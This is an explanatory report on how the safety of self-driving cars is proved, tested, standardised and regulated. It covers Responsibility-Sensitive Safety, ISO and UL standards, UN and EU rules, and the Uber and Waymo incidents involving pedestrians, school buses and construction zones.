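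The safe distance depends on assumed limits on how the cars respond, accelerate and brake. Suppose both cars are travelling at 40 km/h. The rear car takes 0.3 seconds to respond, accelerates at up to 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 7 or more. If the front car brakes at no more than 8, the safe distance is 5.5 metres. If the front car can actually brake at 10, the rear car needs 7 metres, and it could obey the rule by following at 5.5 and still hit the front car. Assuming that the front car's braking is unlimited would remove this risk, but the rear car would then have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these limits.

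The rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) also cover lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, and are claimed to prevent all collisions if everyone follows them. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that the original rules are not written in formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences mechanically. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised part of RSS and proved the absence of collisions with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. That proof covers only movement along the road, but a child entering the road usually comes from the side.

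RSS also needs correct information from the sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle this separately, using at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. They claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a target of one death in a billion hours. Most of the reduction in hours comes from multiplying the two subsystems' failure rates. If each fails once in about 32,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and showing a rate of one in 32,000 takes roughly 95,000 failure-free hours. The calculation would not hold if fog or a parked car defeated both subsystems, because their failures would no longer be independent.

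### The child in the proof

On a residential street, RSS gives pedestrians priority and assumes that a standing pedestrian may set off in any direction, but only for a limited distance. In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' example, the pedestrian accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for half a second and then slows down at the same rate, covering 50 centimetres. The car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around the pedestrian's starting point.

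An adult who notices a car may well behave like this, but a two-year-old chasing a ball may not stop at all. In the 1.9 seconds the car needs to stop, a child who accelerates at the same rate to 3 metres per second and keeps running covers about 3.4 metres, nearly seven times the radius of the circle.

The paper requires the car to stay about 15 metres from someone already running at 10 km/h, although its stated values give only about 5. If the car entered the runner's path at more than the required distance and the runner hit it, the runner is responsible under RSS. On roads where cars have priority, the car may assume that people on the pavement will stay there. It must still brake for anyone who steps out at a safe distance, but under RSS it is not to blame if they step out too close.

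These rules may be a reasonable account of legal fault, but they do not show that a child will be unharmed. Parents and regulators are likely to care more about whether the child is harmed than about who was responsible.

Children behind parked cars are an even harder case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider assuming that every hidden spot contains something moving at the worst possible speed, but reject this as too defensive. Under that assumption, a car would have to pass every parked vehicle at no more than 17 km/h to stop for a child who appears 3 metres ahead. Driving faster means assuming something about how often children appear from behind parked vehicles.

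### Can anyone prove safety on an open street?

The case for proof is strongest when the claims to be proved are modest. Engineers can prove that the car's basic software is free of certain bugs, use rules such as RSS to limit where the car may go, and measure how often the sensors fail. Together these bound how often the car will cause a collision, as long as the assumptions hold. We don't call a human driver unsafe because someone else ran a red light, so supporters of this approach see no reason to require more of a machine.

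One objection is that the controller can be cautious only if the perception system reports its uncertainty accurately. For familiar kinds of input, developers can measure this by comparing the system's confidence with its results. For unfamiliar input, the system must represent the new object differently from known ones, and nobody can guarantee this for objects nobody has seen. If the network represents a costume in the same way as a litter bin, it will make a confident error. On this view, proving safety in an open world would require the system to estimate its own uncertainty perfectly, which is impossible.

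Supporters can accept that conclusion and still defend the narrower claim, since a car that brakes for any solid object doesn't need to detect that the costume is new. It does need the costume to reflect its lidar beams back. Both sides can therefore agree to state the assumptions openly and judge progress by how far researchers weaken them.

A second objection is that the RSS safety result depends mostly on its assumptions about pedestrians. A car that follows RSS can have an accident even when its sensors work, because a child can run out in a way that the rules exclude, or the road can be more slippery than the car's software assumes. RSS is therefore sometimes summarized wrongly as showing that such cars will have accidents only if their sensors fail. It is more accurate to say that they will cause accidents only if their sensors fail, but then the difficult cases are handled by the definition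 of fault and not by the theorem. This objection is more damaging than the first for residential streets, where sudden movements by children are common.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a more general form of proof, in which a verifier shows that an AI system meets a safety specification within a mathematical model of the world. The model should cover every future effect that matters for safety, and overestimate the dangers where it can't be exact. It could allow people to take any action within a stated set, without estimating which is likely. For example, a child might move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. This is much safer than assuming that the child will stop, but it means that a car at 40 km/h must again slow for every child it sees within 5.7 metres.

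Critics of such proposals reply that a proof applies only to the model of the street. Engineers cannot write down everything that affects an encounter, or measure everyone's starting position. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that assumptions "may hold only part of the time" and calls for people to be able to monitor the model while the system runs. In an open environment, such a monitor would need to recognise situations that the model leaves out, which novelty detectors still do poorly.

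### Checking assumptions in place of cases

Once verifiers have a proof, they no longer have to list every kind of child, but they must check that each of its assumptions holds in every encounter, including those with children they have never imagined. For the street at dusk, the assumptions might be that a lidar beam returns from any child's clothing, that no child moves faster than 3 metres per second, and that the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared.

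Such assumptions are often easier to test than the whole car. Any recording that shows how fast children move is useful, even one from a fixed camera, and the result remains valid when developers retrain the network. As before, if three million randomly chosen encounters contain no child moving faster than the assumed maximum speed, verifiers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one encounter in a million contains one. If each of three assumptions fails in at most one encounter in a million, adding the risks shows that the proof fails to apply in at most three in a million, whether or not the failures are independent.

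Under these assumptions, a child inside a cardboard box does not need a separate test if the box reflects the beams and the child moves slowly enough. A child riding on the front of an electric scooter at 6 metres per second violates the speed assumption. Verifiers who studied only children on foot would have found no violation of it in three million encounters.

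## How standards, regulators and developers decide to release

A safety proof may not hold on the road, where a child on a scooter can break one of its assumptions. In practice, a committee decides whether the car may carry passengers, using incomplete test results, estimates and arguments. Standards describe what this evidence must address, and regulators determine who sees it and when. Hardly any standards or regulators specify a number of tests after which testing may stop.

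### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the international standard for harm that road vehicles cause when no component is broken. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous. On the residential street, the four areas might look like this:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult crosses in daylight and the car stops. | The detector sometimes misses a crawling child at dusk, and the developers know it. |
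| Unknown | The car would stop for a child in a cardboard box, but nobody has checked. | The detector misses people in yellow raincoats, and nobody has noticed. |

Developers try to shrink both unsafe areas. When testers discover the problem with yellow raincoats, it becomes a known unsafe case, and a known safe one only after a successful repair. Developers may release the system with some known unsafe cases if they can show that the risk from them is low enough.

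Before release, developers must set an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is tolerable, and derive validation targets from it. If they accept one collision with a pedestrian per 10 million kilometres, a matching target would be about 30 million representative kilometres without such a collision, which would give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is within the limit. They then test the known hazardous scenarios, look for unknown ones, and assess the residual risk. The assessment ends in a recommendation to accept the release, accept it with conditions, or reject it.

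ISO 21448 sets no general figure for acceptable risk or the amount of testing. Developers also can't learn from the standard how large the unknown unsafe area is, so they need indirect evidence, such as the rate at which new kinds of case still appear.

### Standards for scenarios, safety cases and data

ISO 34502 (2022) covers how to choose test scenarios and groups the causes of danger into perception, other traffic and vehicle control. Its benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, so the car should avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions that such a driver could prevent. At 40 km/h, this means the car should avoid hitting a child who is visible from 30 metres away, but is not required to avoid one who first appears 3 metres ahead.

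Developers have to decide where "reasonably foreseeable" ends. If they test speeds up to a limit that covers 99.9 per cent of the children they have recorded, one recorded child in 1,000 is faster than any in the tests. ISO 34502 sets no universal cut-off. Its framework covers motorways and similar roads, so developers must extend it to use it for residential streets.

There is also no agreed definition of a complete set of scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues cite a proposal by Glasmacher and others that a set is complete if it adequately captures all relevant driving situations, but they point out that the proposal leaves "adequately" undefined. They also distinguish completeness from coverage. A scenario file may be in the correct format and still omit a vehicle's speed or have two vehicles drive through each other, so a long list of scenarios can include some that are useless as tests.

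UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists many hazards and topics that the safety case must address, but sets no pass mark for safety. The lists make it harder to overlook something like a stroller or a costume, though they cannot include everything.

For systems that use machine learning, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds requirements on data. Developers derive the properties a data set needs from the safety requirements, then check that the data have those properties and repeat the check as the data change. This resembles the argument for SMIRK's data described earlier. ISO/PAS 8800 gives no minimum number of images of children, so developers must justify the number they choose.

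### What regulators ask to see

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries outside that system, including the United States and Canada. Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its own standards in the coming years (*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

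The rules are built around the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, contrasts this approach with requiring every vehicle to reach a single performance figure. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

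According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global regulation still requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads. UN News (2026) adds that auditors check the manufacturer's safety management over the system's whole life, and that simulators must meet credibility criteria. The amount of evidence an authority will accept as sufficient may depend on guidance that the drafters had not finished when the forum voted. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft from the spring, with a restructured version due in September.

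Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set the European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. A footnote suggests an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on European accident data, but manufacturers can use other measures if they show there is no unreasonable risk. Demonstrating that rate by driving alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 cars driving continuously. Manufacturers therefore need simulation and other evidence to argue that they meet the criterion.

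In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal agency approves the driving software before release. NHTSA can demand information and investigate afterwards. States may add their own conditions, and California requires permits for testing and for deployment. California updated its rules on 28 April 2026, giving its Department of Motor Vehicles new enforcement tools and more data on operations (California State Assembly background paper, 2026).

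| Rules | Who must give evidence | Who judges it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Manufacturer | Approval authority, before release | Safety case, audit, three kinds of test |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Manufacturer | Each country's regulator, under its own law | The same |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Manufacturer | National approval authority, before release | Risk assessment, scenario tests, audit |
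| US federal law | Manufacturer | NHTSA, usually after release | Crash reports, replies to NHTSA's questions, recall filings |
| California permits | Company seeking the permit | Department of Motor Vehicles, before and after release | Permit application, operating data |

None of these rules requires a fixed percentage of coverage. To find out whether the tests included a crawling child at dusk, an authority has to check the safety case or ask.

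### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published more about its release decisions than most developers. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb and colleagues, 2020) describes a review that considers the results of every safety method together and then applies engineering judgement to the particular ODD. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023), also from Waymo, sets the goal as "absence of unreasonable risk" and divides hazards into those of the system's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation in service. The papers explain the method but don't give a full set of numerical pass marks, so an outsider cannot repeat the decision.

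*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2022) describes a fairly concrete criterion. Waymo simulates conflicts in which another road user does something dangerous, then compares the car's responses with those of a model human driver. The scenarios come from human crashes, Waymo's own driving and expert knowledge. Kusano and colleagues report that as Waymo keeps adding scenarios, the collection converges on a representative set for a given operational design domain (ODD).

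That supports stopping, because it implies that further searching would add little. But it applies only to conflicts that somebody else starts. A set of such conflicts can converge while the car still creates dangers itself, for example by driving past a school bus. Each test also starts with the car already in the conflict, so the model driver starts at whatever speed the car had selected.

Waymo's recall filings show who accepts the remaining risk. A Field Safety Committee decides on urgent software changes, and a Safety Board decides on recalls. Before deciding on the school-bus fault described below, the board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Comparing a machine with people is a common method of judging acceptable risk, but it requires the number of encounters as well as the number of violations. Waymo's safety chief, quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation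 into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, said he was confident that the cars outperform human drivers around school buses. He cited thousands of encounters a week nationally and more than 10,000 human violations a year in Austin. A human violation rate can't be calculated from these figures because they don't include how often human drivers in Austin met a stopped bus.

Koopman objects to the reasoning that developers often offer after such incidents. He argues that a dangerous event is still a safety problem even if it hurts no one, because "Getting lucky doesn't scale." He wants companies to follow industry safety standards, accept independent checks and fix an edge case the first time they see it. His objection is persuasive where a company judges its own release by a human benchmark it chose, but it does not establish how much risk is acceptable.

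### The Uber crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. According to the NTSB's 2019 final report, the software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. With the reaction time and braking assumed in earlier examples, a car at that speed can stop within the distance it covers in 1.7 seconds, so the software detected her early enough for the car to stop.

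The software then labelled her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, switching several times, but never as a pedestrian. Each change of label discarded the record of where she had been, so the software could not use her movement to predict that she was crossing. It detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. The designers had added a one-second delay at this point to keep false alarms from causing sudden braking, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

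Uber's list of objects included both pedestrians and bicycles, but according to the NTSB, its design did not account for people crossing the road away from a crossing, even though this happens in every town. Uber had, however, foreseen the danger of the delay before braking and accepted it. The company relied on the safety driver to intervene, but she was looking at her phone. Adding more pictures of people with bicycles to the tests would not have removed the delay.

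### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars already had instructions to stop for school buses and to avoid blocking buses that needed to move. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that these instructions came into conflict after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

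Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers traced the cause in October, and the Field Safety Committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October. Every affected car had the fix by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week that autumn, so the fleet covered roughly 16 million miles in those eight weeks. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

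The developers had listed stopped school buses as a kind of case but undertested them. Their tests of the new release did not reveal that a change in prediction had altered what the car did next to a stopped bus. The filing does not list the tests they ran. Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and treats every mistake without an equipment defect as an edge case. The school-bus fault does not fit this definition well, because it appeared only with the August release. Comparing the old and new software on the same stopped buses might have exposed the fault without adding a new kind of case.

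After October the risk was also known, and Waymo accepted it for as long as it kept the cars driving. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that school districts in Atlanta and Austin asked the company to suspend rides at drop-off and pick-up times. That would have narrowed the ODD and immediately removed most of the risk. According to CBS News, Waymo refused Austin's request.

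### The child in Santa Monica

The nine-year-old whom a Waymo car struck in January 2026 had been hidden by stopped vehicles, a kind of case that developers had discussed for years. The risk was also clear from the surroundings. NTSB investigators found that the car had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

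The unresolved issue is the car's speed before the girl appeared. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its initial and final speeds. Waymo's car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and 17² − 6² = 253. Stopping completely from 15 mph takes less distance, because 15² = 225. With the same reaction time, braking and distance to the girl, a car at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her.

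The car had left the 15 mph zone, so 17 mph was legal. This case was foreseen, and choosing that speed on that street meant accepting some risk of hitting a child who ran out. Neither federal agency had announced a final finding by late November 2026.

### Asking a person for help

A car that meets something unfamiliar can stop and ask a remote assistant, a person in an office who sees its camera images and advises it. Koopman argues that robotaxis cannot operate generally without such people, because the developers will never catch all the edge cases in training. In his view, companies understate the role when they describe it as optional advice. For the arrangement to be safe, he lists four conditions:

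- The car must recognise that it needs help.
- The assistant must understand the situation, including what happened before the request.
- The assistant must have enough time, and enough control over the car, to solve the problem.
- The company must keep the assistants' own mistakes rare, through training, qualification and monitoring.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the school-bus recall, tested this arrangement. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms. The car sent a query to an assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and no one was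 hurt.

The car met Koopman's first condition, since it stopped and asked. The assistant's wrong answer then overrode the car's correct decision to wait. The preliminary findings do not explain why the assistant gave that answer, so the cause could be poor images, haste or a slip. A safer design might require a second opinion before a car that has stopped for a possible school bus moves again.

Assistants' errors also count towards the failure rate. If a car asks for help in one encounter in 10,000 and the assistant is wrong one time in 100, the car will get one wrong answer per million encounters. If every wrong answer led to a failure, these errors alone would reach the limit of one failure in a million from the earlier example. Verifiers therefore need to test the assistants together with the car, using the images and delays they will have in service.

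There can also be too few assistants when many cars need help at once. Koopman mentions power cuts, hurricanes and earthquakes. If a power cut darkened the traffic lights and 1,000 cars asked for help at the same time, 50 assistants taking 30 seconds per request would need ten minutes to handle them all. A test that sends one request at a time would not reveal this delay.

### What should reopen testing

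The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report certain events. Under UL 4600, developers should also attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to the claims in the safety case. For the claim that no child moves faster than 3 metres per second, the indicator could be the number of children the cars record exceeding that speed. Recording the child on the scooter would then disprove the claim without a collision, and the developers would have to revise the argument and test again.

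The incidents suggest several other reasons to reopen testing:

- *A new software release.* The school-bus fault arose from a change to prediction, so the developers need to retest behaviour that they did not mean to change.
- *A single serious event.* NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after a media report of one incident. Given how far the fleet drove each week, NHTSA thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened.
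- *A correct detection followed by a wrong response.* In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo cars on faster roads could detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. A test that scores only perception would pass them.
- *A move into new conditions.* Freeways brought in construction zones at speeds that a residential street never has.
- *The same failure after a repair.*

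In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the recorded school-bus incidents came after the company had finished installing a fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

That record is some evidence of improvement. It covers roughly 20 school weeks, excluding the summer holidays. If the period were a fair sample with a steady number of bus encounters, the rate would be below about one citation every seven weeks, with 95 per cent confidence. During the faulty release there were 12 citations in about seven weeks. But the count begins just after the last citation, which makes the rate look lower, and citations miss any violation that no camera or police officer records. NHTSA can ask for the cars'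 logs, which would show how many buses they met and what they did each time.

A repair can appear finished too early, as happened with Waymo's cars in freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that entered these zones at speed because they failed to recognise the zones or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo suspended freeway driving, began installing new software on 16 June and, according to the updated NHTSA filing, started to return to freeways nine days later. In November, after a series of incidents in which its cars entered active construction zones, California barred them from freeways and Waymo halted freeway driving nationwide.

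The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports two further recalls on 19 November. One followed a collision in which a car was obeying a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this problem on 6 November. The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy.
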